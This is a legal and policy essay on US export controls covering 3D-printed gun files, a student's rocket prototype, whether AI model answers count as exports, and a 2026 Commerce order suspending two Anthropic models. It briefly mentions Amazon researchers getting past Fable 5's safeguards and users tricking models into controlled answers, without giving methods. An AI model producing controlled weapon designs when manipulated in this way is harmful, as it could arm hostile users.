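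The closest thing to a restriction on privately made designs outside the nuclear field is the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets the Patent Office order an inventor to keep an application secret when a defence agency says that disclosure would harm national security. Thousands of these orders are in force, and some cover inventions that the government did not pay for. But the government learns of these inventions through patent applications, and a person who wants to keep a missile design to herself has no reason to apply for a patent.

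### Gun files as exports

Export law can apply again when a private person publishes a design, and the longest test of this has involved guns. In May 2013 Cody Wilson, a Texas law student, fired a 3D-printed pistol and posted its files through his organisation, Defense Distributed. People downloaded them at least 100,000 times in two days, according to *Ghost Guns*, a journal article on the dispute. The State Department then wrote to Wilson to review whether ten files needed its authorisation, citing the ITAR's ban on unlicensed exports of technical data, as techyes' *3d printed gun files pulled offline after state department letter* recounts. The department considered uploading the blueprint an export in itself, Valley News reports, so the letter did not depend on any particular foreigner having received the files.

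Wilson took the files down. The department took two years to decide that some of them were controlled. This kind of open-ended delay had troubled the judges in the Bernstein case. Defense Distributed sued in 2015, and in 2016 a federal appeals court declined, by two votes to one, to suspend the rules while the case went on. The majority gave more weight to national security than to a temporary limit on speech, and did not decide whether the files were speech.

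The government settled in 2018, agreeing to let anyone publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 towards the plaintiffs' legal costs. Federal law already let people make guns at home, so the settlement changed only what they could post. Price (2018) nevertheless wrote in *3D-Printed Guns Are Legal in America Starting Tomorrow* that making guns at home would become legal on 1 August. A group of states sued, and on 31 July a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement. The next year he set it aside because the department had not properly explained its change of position.

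In January 2020 the Trump administration moved most non-automatic firearms from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* still includes fully automatic guns, but Commerce now controls ordinary pistols. The EAR do not control published information, so the move alone would have freed published files for these guns. Commerce therefore wrote the exception that keeps control over files ready to feed into a machine tool or 3D printer. The exception does not cover a drawing that explains a gun to a reader, and how much preparation a file can need and still count as "ready" is open to interpretation.

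States sued again, and a judge in Seattle blocked the part of the transfer that dealt with files. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit lifted that order because Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List. The same bar had defeated Phil Karn's 1996 attempt to get his diskette off the list, but this time it protected a decision to remove items.

Defense Distributed has published its files again since 2020, but it now screens visitors and refuses people outside the United States (Krause 2026, *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*). The control therefore works on a known organisation with a lawyer and an address, but much less well on others. According to Wikiwand's *3D-printed firearm*, the legal action prompted enthusiasts to set up decentralised groups whose members are mostly anonymous and often live outside the United States.

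### What the courts say now

The dispute has since moved from export law to state criminal law. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime for anyone without a manufacturer's licence or registration to print a gun, and for anyone to distribute printable gun files to an unlicensed person in the state. *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* (Josh C) reports that a 2022 amendment made the offence more serious. The statute defines "distribute" very broadly, to include displaying, lending and sharing (reproduced in Blackman and Flores, 2026, *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*). Distribution still requires a recipient, so someone in New Jersey who generates a gun file and leaves it on her own computer breaks the law only when she starts to print.

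Defense Distributed argued that the ban on distribution violated the First Amendment because all computer code is speech. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, unanimously rejected the argument. Judge Cheryl Krause wrote that code can be speech but that "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose, use or intent is not. She disagreed with the Sixth Circuit's comparison of code to a musical score, because playing music is always expressive and a score cannot perform a task by itself. She also borrowed an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, noting that robbing a bank might be an excellent way to teach bank robbery but that nobody has a right to do it.

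Under the ruling, judges have to look at five things:

- the technical nature of the code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom through it
- its purpose
- what, if anything, it communicates

Krause did not apply this test to gun files. She held that the complaint had not explained what the files contained or how anyone used them, and the plaintiffs had turned down a chance to add those details. She also observed that design files may not fit the older distinction between source code and object code.

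Both sides have claimed more than the ruling supports. Everytown Law's *In groundbreaking decision third circuit finds no constitutional barrier to regulating distribution*, from a gun-control group, maintains that the reasoning "fully applies" to code for printing guns. The Second Amendment Foundation's *SAF Files Petition for Rehearing in New Jersey 3D Printing Lawsuit* (2026), from the other plaintiff, attributes the loss largely to technicalities. The foundation is right that the files' status is undecided, but the court's test is more than a technicality, because a publisher in the Third Circuit must now show that its code expresses something before the First Amendment applies. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) saw some benefit for technology companies, since the court confirmed that code can qualify for First Amendment protection.

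The plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August. Their lawyers, Blackman and Flores, argue that judges should treat code that communicates as speech from the start, and consider what the code does only when they weigh the government's reasons for restricting it. New Jersey declined to respond until the Court asked it to, then filed its opposition on 25 November, according to the docket in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The justices had not acted on the petition by early December. Because half of the petition concerns whether the case belongs in Texas, they could take the case without deciding the question about code.

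The rulings on home-made guns themselves are also unsettled. In March 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a federal rule that treats some kits of gun parts as firearms. But Tom's Hardware's *Federal judge strikes down ATF 'ghost gun' rule for 3D printed parts* reports a decision against the rule as it applies to 3D-printed parts.

### Guns on request

In October 2026 Wilson presented "GatGPT", which he calls an AI that can generate guns, and its first product, a handgun. *We Regret to Inform You That "GatGPT" Is Exactly What It Sounds* (Landymore, 2026) describes the printed gun as working. *Notorious 3D-Printed Gun Activist Debuts 'AI That Can Generate Guns'* (Hawking, 2026) relays the doubts of a firearms historian, who told the news site The Verge that the AI seemed to have left part of the gun unfinished for no apparent reason. The design itself adds little to the free gun files already online.

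The New Jersey ban applies to whoever distributes a file, and the Commerce rule applies to files posted on the internet. Someone who uses an AI agent on her own computer to design a gun gets a new file that nobody posted or distributed to her. Rules in New Jersey and about a third of the other states may apply, but only once she prints the gun.

*Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (Lieb 2026) reports that a new New York law could force companies to equip the 3D printers they sell with technology that blocks gun making, and that California is considering the same. This is the only one of these measures that would apply regardless of who made the file or how the user got it. Lieb also notes doubts about whether the technology can work and worries about privacy. The printer would have to recognise a gun part from its shape, and an unfamiliar design from an AI model would presumably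 be harder to recognise than a well-known one.

### The $96 launcher

In March 2026, Alisher Khojayev, an independent builder and student at Los Angeles Valley College, posted a video and the files for a prototype guided rocket and launcher. He said the hardware had cost about $96. SOFX's *Open-Source $96 MANPADS Prototype Published to GitHub, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) dates the release to 11 March. GitHub is a website where programmers share code, and a MANPADS is a missile that one person can carry and fire at an aircraft.

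Khojayev had shown less than that name suggests. He called the project a proof of concept. 3D Printing Industry reports that he tested the motor on the ground several times before fitting it to the rocket, and mentions no flight. Ynetnews' *This dirt-cheap 3D-printed missile is raising red flags for security agencies worldwide* describes the system for tracking aircraft as a proposal. A rocket that has not publicly flown or been shown to find a target is far from a weapon that threatens aircraft. Ynetnews also compares the prototype's price with the roughly $480,000 price of an American Stinger missile, which is misleading because much of the Stinger's price pays for capabilities the prototype lacked.

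AI's role in the project is unclear. Ynetnews lists AI among the cheap technologies behind it but does not explain what it did, and 3D Printing Industry describes only ordinary simulation and drawing software. The case is therefore evidence of what a student can do with free tools, not of what an AI agent can design.

SOFX and Ynetnews report alarm among security officials and experts, but neither they nor 3D Printing Industry mention any removal of the files, government demand or charge against Khojayev. If the files were removed, the legal reason is not public. In principle, the State Department could take the position it took with Wilson in 2013. The 2020 transfer to Commerce applied to firearms, while guided missiles and their launchers stayed on the Munitions List, so the ITAR would still govern technical data about them. The ITAR's public-domain exclusion may not protect someone who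 simply posts files, because it depends on approved channels. In 2015 the department proposed stating explicitly that putting technical data on the internet without permission is an export, but it never adopted that wording.

Any such demand would be based on the posting of the design. Until 11 March the design was on its maker's computer, where export law did not apply to it and no official had any reason to look.

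## Is an AI model's answer an export?

Khojayev designed his own rocket and posted the files himself, so officials looking for an exporter would start with him. If he had lived abroad and an American company's model had designed the rocket for him, the design would have crossed a border before he shared it with anyone. The definitions in export rules are broad enough to cover that situation, although nobody wrote them with it in mind.

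### Defined by use

Under eCFR's *§ 120.33 Technical data*, the ITAR control information "required for the design, development, production, manufacture, assembly, operation" or repair of a military item. The EAR control "information necessary for" developing, producing or using a listed item. Neither definition specifies who or what must produce the information, so a model's answer qualifies just as an engineer's drawing does if a workshop could use them for the same purpose. Just Security's contributors conclude that existing law clearly allows the government to treat a model's outputs as exports.

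Many answers about weapons still fall outside the definitions. The ITAR exclude "general system descriptions", so a model can explain to anyone what a guidance system does. The EAR exclude much more, because they cover only the technology an item needs to reach its controlled performance. In an example from BIS, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster, so techniques that get a manufacturer no further than 399 MHz are not covered. A model that taught a foreign customer only those techniques would not release controlled technology.

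The definitions also seem to assume that the information is correct. A drawing of a part that would crack on first use is hardly "necessary" for making a working one, so a provider might argue in its defense that its model's design was wrong. The regulations do not address errors, and officials could reply that a mostly correct design still saves an engineer most of the work.

The answer must also reach a foreign person. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* and the ITAR both cover written exchanges as well as conversations. An essay in the Harvard Law Review treats it as obvious that a provider releases each output to the user, but it is more doubtful whether access to a model is itself an export.

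### Who sent it?

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with the authority "to determine and control the sending of items" out of the country. This definition excludes a user in Shanghai and supports Just Security's case against the AI company, which decides whom to admit and which safeguards to install. The ITAR do not define "exporter", but the State Department explained in 2016 that when a foreign person actually obtains technical data, the exporter is whoever provided the access, a description that fits an AI provider fairly well.

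In 2009 BIS advised a company renting out computing power that it was not the exporter of data its customers produced on its machines. AI companies could counter that they also rent out a machine, and that the customer decides what to make with it. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that many developers want the duties to fall mainly on users and downstream access, since the technology itself stays on American servers.

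The comparison with rented computing is weak when the customer brings only a question. A customer renting computers in 2009 supplied the program and the data, but a customer who asks a model for a design gets the engineering from the provider. The comparison is stronger when an engineer uploads her own half-finished design and asks an agent to check the loads.

A third company, the host, often sells access to a developer's model inside its own product. The host opens the account, knows the customer and can refuse service, while the developer may see only text. Under the EAR's wording, the host looks more like the exporter. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's note to clients, warns companies that build a controlled model into their tools or agents that they may need their own compliance controls.

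A user in the United States can also be the exporter. Suppose she tells an agent to design a controlled part and find a cheap workshop to make it, and the agent emails the drawing to a firm in Vietnam. She had authority over sending the drawing, so she has probably exported it, even if she never looked at the agent's list of workshops.

### When someone tricks the model

Civil penalties under both sets of regulations are based on strict liability, so the government need not prove that the exporter was careless or meant harm. Criminal conviction requires a wilful violation. A Just Security article argues that a developer does not automatically escape civil liability when a user tricks its model into giving a controlled answer.

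That is probably right, but strict liability removes only the question of fault. The government must still show that the company exported something. If a burglar steals a manufacturer's drawings, the manufacturer has a good argument that it sent nothing abroad. A deceived AI provider has a weaker argument, because its own system composed the answer and sent it to an account the provider had opened.

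The catch-all rules apply when an exporter knows of a forbidden use, so it matters what a provider knew. The EAR count "an awareness of a high probability" as knowledge. A company that tests its model and finds that it can produce controlled designs is closer to that awareness than one that never tested. The law could therefore discourage testing, although the EAR also treat wilful avoidance of facts as evidence of knowledge.

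Providers can reduce their legal exposure, but eliminating it is harder. Steptoe's *Artificial Intelligence and the Landscape of US National Security Law* (2024), a law firm's guide, notes that some regulators explicitly consider a company's compliance programme when deciding on enforcement. Perfect compliance is impossible because an expert may need hours to decide whether one document is controlled, while a model answers in seconds and cannot reliably identify its user. Just Security's contributors add that a provider could refuse every question near a controlled subject, but the control lists cover so much of aerospace, manufacturing and electronics that the model would lose much of its value.

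### Answers built from public sources

The easiest case is a model that recites a published paper word for word. Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, the paper remains published no matter who repeats it. Even recitation is less safe under the ITAR, because the text may come from a website that is not among its approved channels.

At the other extreme, an agent such as RocketAgent searches with a simulator until it finds a design that works. Its final figures may not appear in any source, so the exclusions seem unlikely to cover them.

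The dispute is mostly about answers that gather dozens of public facts into one usable set of instructions. Just Security's contributors think the government can control these, but Steptoe's lawyers doubt BIS could. They wrote that controlling a compilation a person could have put together from public sources would go "well beyond existing BIS guidance" and be difficult to administer. They expected the question to matter more once models could produce truly new ideas.

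Steptoe has the better reading of the EAR. The presidential order on classified information expressly lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if the combination reveals something the individual items do not. The EAR's rules on published information have no such clause, which suggests that combining public facts does not by itself make them controlled.

But another ITAR rule could defeat this argument. A company needs approval to provide a defense service to a foreign person even if the service relies only on public-domain information. An answer assembled from public sources might therefore still need approval as a defense service. A general summary of public reports would seldom amount to help with a particular weapon, but an agent that revises a foreign customer's missile design over several weeks would look much more like a consultant. Nobody has tested whether a company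 "furnishes" assistance when its software does the work without any employee knowing.

Both exclusions depend on whether the public can get the information. A model's reply goes to one account, and the next person who asks may get a different text. Providers might also argue that an answer is public because anyone can use the model, but a consultant does not publish his advice by taking calls from anyone who rings.

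If the user later publishes the reply on an open website, the EAR generally stop controlling it, but this does not undo an earlier release to a foreign user. Oddly, a provider that posted every answer on a public page would therefore have fewer problems with the EAR than one that kept them private, even though it would spread the information much further.

### The First Amendment objection

People who think assembled public knowledge should stay free have a constitutional argument as well as a textual one. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment likely protects text from a language model, at least when a person uses the model as a tool. They also argue that restricting access to models through their providers' interfaces would be an administrative prior restraint, the same defect the judges found in Bernstein's case. Their paper proposes a legal framework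 for constraining dangerous AI, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the constitutional obstacle.

The best precedent for the government is *United States v. Edler Industries*, a 1978 case about an aerospace company that gave technical help to a French firm. The Ninth Circuit upheld the control on technical data but read it narrowly, to cover only data significantly and directly related to specific items on the Munitions List. If the information also had peaceful uses, the exporter had to know, or have reason to know, that the recipient intended a military use. An AI provider whose customer lied about his purpose could rely on that knowledge requirement, even if the regulations impose strict liability.

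The Supreme Court ruled more favorably for the government in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). It upheld a ban on giving expert advice to foreign groups that the government lists as terrorist, even advice on lawful subjects. The ban did not cover people who spoke independently of those groups. It therefore resembles a rule against designing weapons for a particular foreign customer, but not a rule against explaining a subject to the public.

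The First Amendment objection to controlling a model's answers as exports is weakest when the user is a foreigner abroad. If an answer is protected because a person uses the model as a tool, that user probably has no First Amendment rights to assert, so the provider would have to claim the speech as its own. The objection is much stronger for Americans, who may lawfully read the answer, because a provider that cannot verify who is asking may be able to comply only by refusing everyone. A court would have to decide whether an export rule with this effect is really a restriction on domestic speech.

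### One request, several users

Suppose a user asks an agent for a workshop drawing of the part that gives a listed milling machine its precision, and the agent produces a correct drawing that includes unpublished details. A second request is for a part of a guided missile on the Munitions List, so the ITAR apply instead of the EAR. The table shows how American law would probably treat the two drawings if an American provider sent them from its own servers.

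| User | Milling machine part (EAR) | Missile part (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| American citizen or permanent resident, in Ohio | Free | Free |
| South African on a work visa, in Ohio | May need a licence, as a deemed export | Needs approval |
| Canadian who was once a Chinese citizen, on a work visa in Ohio | Probably free, since only the Canadian citizenship counts | Prohibited in practice, since the Chinese citizenship counts too |
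| Canadian, in Canada | Probably free | Needs approval unless an exemption applies |
| Russian, in Russia | Prohibited in practice | Prohibited in practice |

The first row is Case A, a citizen who uses a closed model at home. eCFR's *§ 120.54 Activities that are not exports, reexports, retransfers, or temporary imports* expressly excludes from exports technical data that a person in the United States sends to a US person there. If she asks the same question from Paris, the answer leaves the country and becomes an export, though an exemption may cover it. The middle rows are for foreign users inside the United States, and the last two are Case B, a foreign user of an American closed model.

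The form of a program can also matter. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, a deemed export includes source code but not object code. If the South African in Ohio asked for a control program for the milling machine, the readable source code might need a licence, but the compiled object code would not.

In Case C, the user runs an open-weight model on rented computers. If the computers are in Virginia and the user is in Turkey, the drawing crosses the American border. The 2009 BIS advice suggests that the company renting out the computers is not the exporter, and the user is outside the United States, so there may be an export with no exporter the government could charge. If the computers are also in Turkey, there is probably no export from the United States.

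In Case D, the provider is foreign. Steptoe's lawyers say that an answer may fall outside the EAR if the model runs entirely abroad and was trained on no controlled American data. If it was trained on such data, the EAR's *de minimis* rule could apply in principle, since it covers foreign technology when controlled American technology mixed into it exceeds a set share of its value. Nobody can readily say which training documents produced a given drawing, let alone what they were worth, so it is hard to imagine BIS enforcing the rule here.

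When an American uses a foreign model, her question may be the export. If she uploads a controlled drawing and asks the model to improve it, she has sent the drawing abroad. She needs no American licence to receive the improved version, but the EAR apply to items in the United States, so she may need one to send it out again.

### Foreign staff and unreleased models

AI companies' own researchers also use the models, and many are foreign nationals. The versions they use may be more capable than the public ones and lack their safeguards. If one of these foreign employees gets a controlled answer, even inside the United States, the company may have made a deemed export. BIS's *Deemed exports* guidance exempts permanent residents and naturalised citizens, but not people on work visas. According to Loveless's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, the June 2026 order on Anthropic's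 models expressly covered the company's foreign employees.

The government has prosecuted people over deemed exports in research. John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, received a four-year prison sentence in 2009, partly for giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to technical data from an Air Force drone project. He had been warned that the rules applied, so his case is little guide to how the law would treat an employee who gets a controlled answer by accident.

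Universities and defence contractors manage this risk with a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may see controlled information and how the organisation will check compliance. Writers in Just Security recommend that AI laboratories adopt such plans. The laboratories would log how staff use internal models, screen personnel, restrict access to systems and buildings, train employees and hold regular audits.

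These plans would need some changes at an AI laboratory. A contractor's plan usually protects known files in a known place, most simply by keeping certain people away from them. A laboratory does not know which answers are controlled until somebody reads them, so it has to rely mostly on logging. Excluding all foreign staff from the best models would be simpler, but the laboratory would lose much of its talent, and Steptoe's lawyers warn that reserving jobs by citizenship or national origin alone can break anti-discrimination law.

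Logs would at least give a laboratory evidence of what it released and to whom. Deemed exports are probably the easiest part of the problem to manage, because an employer already knows its employees' nationalities and can see what they ask the model.

### The same answer in Europe

European and British law would apply to the drawing in a similar way. Both base their definition of technology on the Wassenaar Arrangement's, which, as SIPRI quotes it, closely matches the one in the EAR. Both exempt basic scientific research and information in the public domain. For dual-use items, their public-domain test resembles the looser American one, so information on an open website generally qualifies.

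The EU's dual-use regulation defines "exporter" in a way that suits online services better than the American definition does. It covers anyone who decides to transmit controlled technology electronically outside the Union or to make it available there in electronic form. A French company whose model gave the milling machine drawing to a user in Brazil would find it hard to deny making the drawing available, but it could argue that it never decided to provide that particular drawing.

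Neither the EU nor Britain has a general deemed export rule. A Chinese student could usually read the drawing without a licence in Berlin but might need one in Ohio. The exceptions are for weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, where European rules can cover help given to a foreign visitor.

Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI has called for national authorities to publish clearer guidance on how they apply these definitions to AI. *AI and Intellectual Property*, by the British barristers' chambers 3PB, makes the broader complaint that lawmakers wrote the UK's rules for physical goods and human inventors.

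### No official answer yet

Neither the State Department nor BIS appears to have issued guidance on AI outputs as of early December 2026. BIS's *Guidance & Frequently Asked Questions* lists advice on advanced computing, encryption and cybersecurity. The bureau's latest AI rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect in November and deals with chips and the use of computing power from abroad.

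A company can ask either department whether a particular item is controlled, but it must have an item to describe. An AI provider cannot submit every answer its model might give. It could ask about a category of answers, but a candid request might be used as evidence that the provider knew what its model could do.

A proposal in Just Security calls for the departments to set strict expectations for the most sensitive technologies and looser ones for the rest, because no filter will stop every controlled answer. BIS has so far taken a less targeted approach. Its June 2026 letter to Anthropic covered whole models and did not identify any controlled outputs.

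## What happened when the United States put two AI models under export control?

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. He ordered the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any destination, or to any "foreign person" wherever located, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) describes it as the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to frontier models, the most capable ones available.

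Anthropic had released both models three days earlier. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was available only to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. The government was worried about cyberattacks, not weapon designs, and acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past some of Fable 5's safeguards.

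The two sides disagreed about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company refused, according to the law professor Alan Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic responded in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that every other model it tried, including a Chinese one, could reproduce the most serious result. Anthropic ran those tests itself, but the government has published no evidence against them.

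### Eighteen days

Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, whom the order did not cover. Its older models stayed available.

A provider typically knows a customer's email address, payment card and rough location, none of which proves citizenship. Requests that come through other firms' products, which Greenberg Traurig's lawyers warn about, are even harder to sort. One company's coding tool could send requests from staff in Ohio and Toronto through the same account.

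The shutdown affected people with no plausible link to the threat. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, lost access to the two models while it was evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes. He lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the number at more than 100, all American companies or federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time and left the restriction on Fable 5 in place.

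The list avoided the nationality problem because Commerce approved organisations, so nobody had to check individual employees. This was practical for Mythos 5, which already had few users, but would not have been for Fable 5, which Anthropic had offered to hundreds of millions of people. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 became available worldwide again the next day.

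### Emerging technology

According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, BIS had sent is-informed letters fairly regularly before, mostly to require chip companies to get licences for sales to particular Chinese buyers. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign buyer, and Lutnick cited two legal grounds for it.

Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, as printed in the U.S. Code, tells Commerce to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. It allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export", so Congress clearly had is-informed letters in mind. But Commerce may use this power only on technology that the government has already identified through a process involving several departments and public comment.

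There is no public sign that anyone put Fable 5 or Mythos 5 through that process. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had no interagency review and needed none (S&P Global, 2026). He was contrasting these letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments help to review. He may be right about BIS's usual practice, but that does not explain how the models qualified under section 4817. Commerce asked for public comments on AI as a possible emerging technology in 2018 and could cite that notice, but the notice set no controls and came years before these models existed.

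Section 4817 has another limit that Commerce's critics seem to have underused. The Berman Amendment protects "informational materials", such as publications and films, from the President's emergency economic powers, and section 4817 applies the same protection to any control that Commerce makes under it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the amendment as a limit that the EAR lack, which is true of most of the EAR. No court has decided whether an AI model, or what it writes, counts as informational material.

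### Military intelligence

Lutnick's other ground was section 744.22 of the EAR (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses*). Under it, BIS may require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea. Lutnick wrote that he feared this kind of diversion, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

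The obvious objection is that a rule about a handful of countries cannot justify a worldwide licence requirement. Commerce's best reply is that the rule limits where the dangerous use must be, but not where the export goes. A Russian officer could open an account in Canada under a false name, so a sale to Canada can carry the risk, especially when the seller cannot tell its customers apart. That is a reasonable argument for covering more than the named countries, but it is much harder to describe sales to every foreign person as "specific exports". In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for its fear, but calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

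The rule also defines "military-intelligence end use" narrowly, as developing, producing, operating or maintaining military items to support an armed service's intelligence arm. Lutnick did not explain which such uses the models made possible. A controlled design for a reconnaissance drone would fit the definition more easily than a list of software flaws does, so section 744.22 might work better against weapon designs than it did when Commerce applied it to the models.

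Officials review licence applications under this section with a presumption of denial, so applying would have been a poor option for Anthropic. The company negotiated instead.

### Is access an export?

Both grounds assume that Anthropic was exporting something. Rozenshtein separates three things that Commerce might have wanted to control: the model's trained parameters, its answers, and access to the running model. The parameters are the easiest to treat as controlled technology, but they stay on the provider's servers, so a control on them would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff. Commerce has a fair argument that individual answers are exports, but Lutnick's letter named whole models, not particular answers. The legal dispute is therefore mostly about access.

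BIS's earlier advice favours Anthropic. In January 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) told a company that renting out computing power was not subject to the EAR, because the company sent its customers no goods, software or technology, and that it did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. A January 2011 opinion took the same approach to foreign employees who maintain a cloud provider's machines. *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014) concluded that a provider exports no software when customers use a program on a server without downloading it. DeButts (2014), a lawyer writing at the time, thought this completed the guidance on how companies could legally sell online software abroad. The opinions were still on BIS's website in June 2026.

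The meaning of "release" is also a problem for Commerce, because a release has to reveal the technology to a foreign person. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access alone is not enough. Fable 5's users see their own questions and the model's replies, but not its parameters, internal structure or source code. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as releasing the model.

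In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate the remote use of controlled technology. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both take the bill as a sign that BIS lacked this power. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, because legislators sometimes write a bill only to remove doubt.

Commerce can answer that BIS wrote each opinion for one company and one set of facts, and warned in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations. In the 2014 opinion, BIS found no export of software but said that there "may be export of technology in this context". That might cover an AI model that supplies engineering its customer lacked. Andrew Reddie, writing for Tech Policy Press, describes what crosses the border as "access to capability rather than possession of technology", and Commerce could argue that export controls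 are meant to govern such access.

The Harvard essay predicts that Commerce will cite the risk of distillation, which means training a rival model on the answers of a better one. A foreign laboratory that sends a model enough questions can copy some of its abilities without obtaining its parameters. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this, so the company would find it awkward to deny the danger.

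In reply, the essay compares the models to compiled software. A skilled person can, with much labor, reconstruct approximate source code from object code, yet the deemed export rule does not cover object code. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one. Distillation also takes an enormous number of questions. That risk might justify limiting how much one customer can ask, but it does little to justify stopping a Canadian programmer from asking anything.

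Commerce therefore has the weaker case on whether access alone is an export, but for missile designs it might not need to win that argument. Under the 2009 opinion, even a service outside the EAR requires a licence if the provider knows it will directly assist missile development in certain countries. An AI company that knew it was helping such a programme would also need a licence, whether or not access to its model is an export. BIS would have to prove what the company knew, and a company that cannot identify its users will often know very little.

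### Legion LegalTech

Anthropic was best placed to challenge the order in court, but it chose to cooperate. It had reasons to do so beyond the legal ones. Bove notes that investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May and that it had filed to go public. It was also already suing the government over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued instead. The California company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers are Canadians who work in Canada. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, and called the harm to its business "immediate, irreparable, and existential". According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), it argued that Commerce had exceeded its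 powers under the Export Control Reform Act and that the models counted as informational materials.

The Act exempts most export control decisions from the usual law on court review of federal agencies. Legion therefore had to show that Commerce had exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution, which is harder than showing that it had reasoned badly. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, so a judge had nothing left to set aside.

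No court appears to have ruled on the order by early December 2026. The government could argue that the case is moot, and Legion could answer that Commerce has kept the right to issue such an order again. Officials similarly changed the rules on encryption exports before the courts could reach a final judgment in Phil Karn's and Daniel Bernstein's cases.

### What Anthropic agreed to

Lutnick's withdrawal letter, as summarised by Spencer Fane, lists three commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and tell the government about malicious activity. In its own announcement, the company also promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with computing power and staff for joint research. The full terms are not public.

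Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The company says the classifier blocks more than 99% of attempts to use the technique Amazon reported, but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, Commerce's testing body, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If so, the order changed the company's relationship with the government more than it fixed a weak product.

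Commerce said it could reimpose the requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. It did not say what change would be enough, and lawyers at Spencer Fane note that the letter does not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal.

The government stopped blocking exports but still required much of the disclosure, as it did in the encryption settlement of 2000. But the encryption rules were public and applied to every company, while these terms bind only Anthropic. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, complained at Kessler's hearing that the government was increasingly making major policy through private letters.

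Other companies seem to have taken notice. President Trump's executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary system for showing new models to the government and expressly disclaimed any mandatory licensing. Kessler told the committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the system. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model only to a short list of partners at the government's request. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described these events as the beginnings of a new regulatory regime. OpenAI may have had its own reasons for agreeing, but it had just seen what could happen to a company that refused.

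### One switch for every user

When Cody Wilson took down his gun files in 2013, people still had the copies they had already downloaded. Commerce could cut off every user's access to Fable 5 within hours because none of them had a copy. A government can therefore still deny access to a closed model after its release, which it could not do with Wilson's files or PGP.

Anyone who had obtained a design from the models between 9 and 12 June would still have it after the suspension, and the letter did not ask Anthropic to look for such people. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), so investigators who moved quickly could probably have traced some of them.

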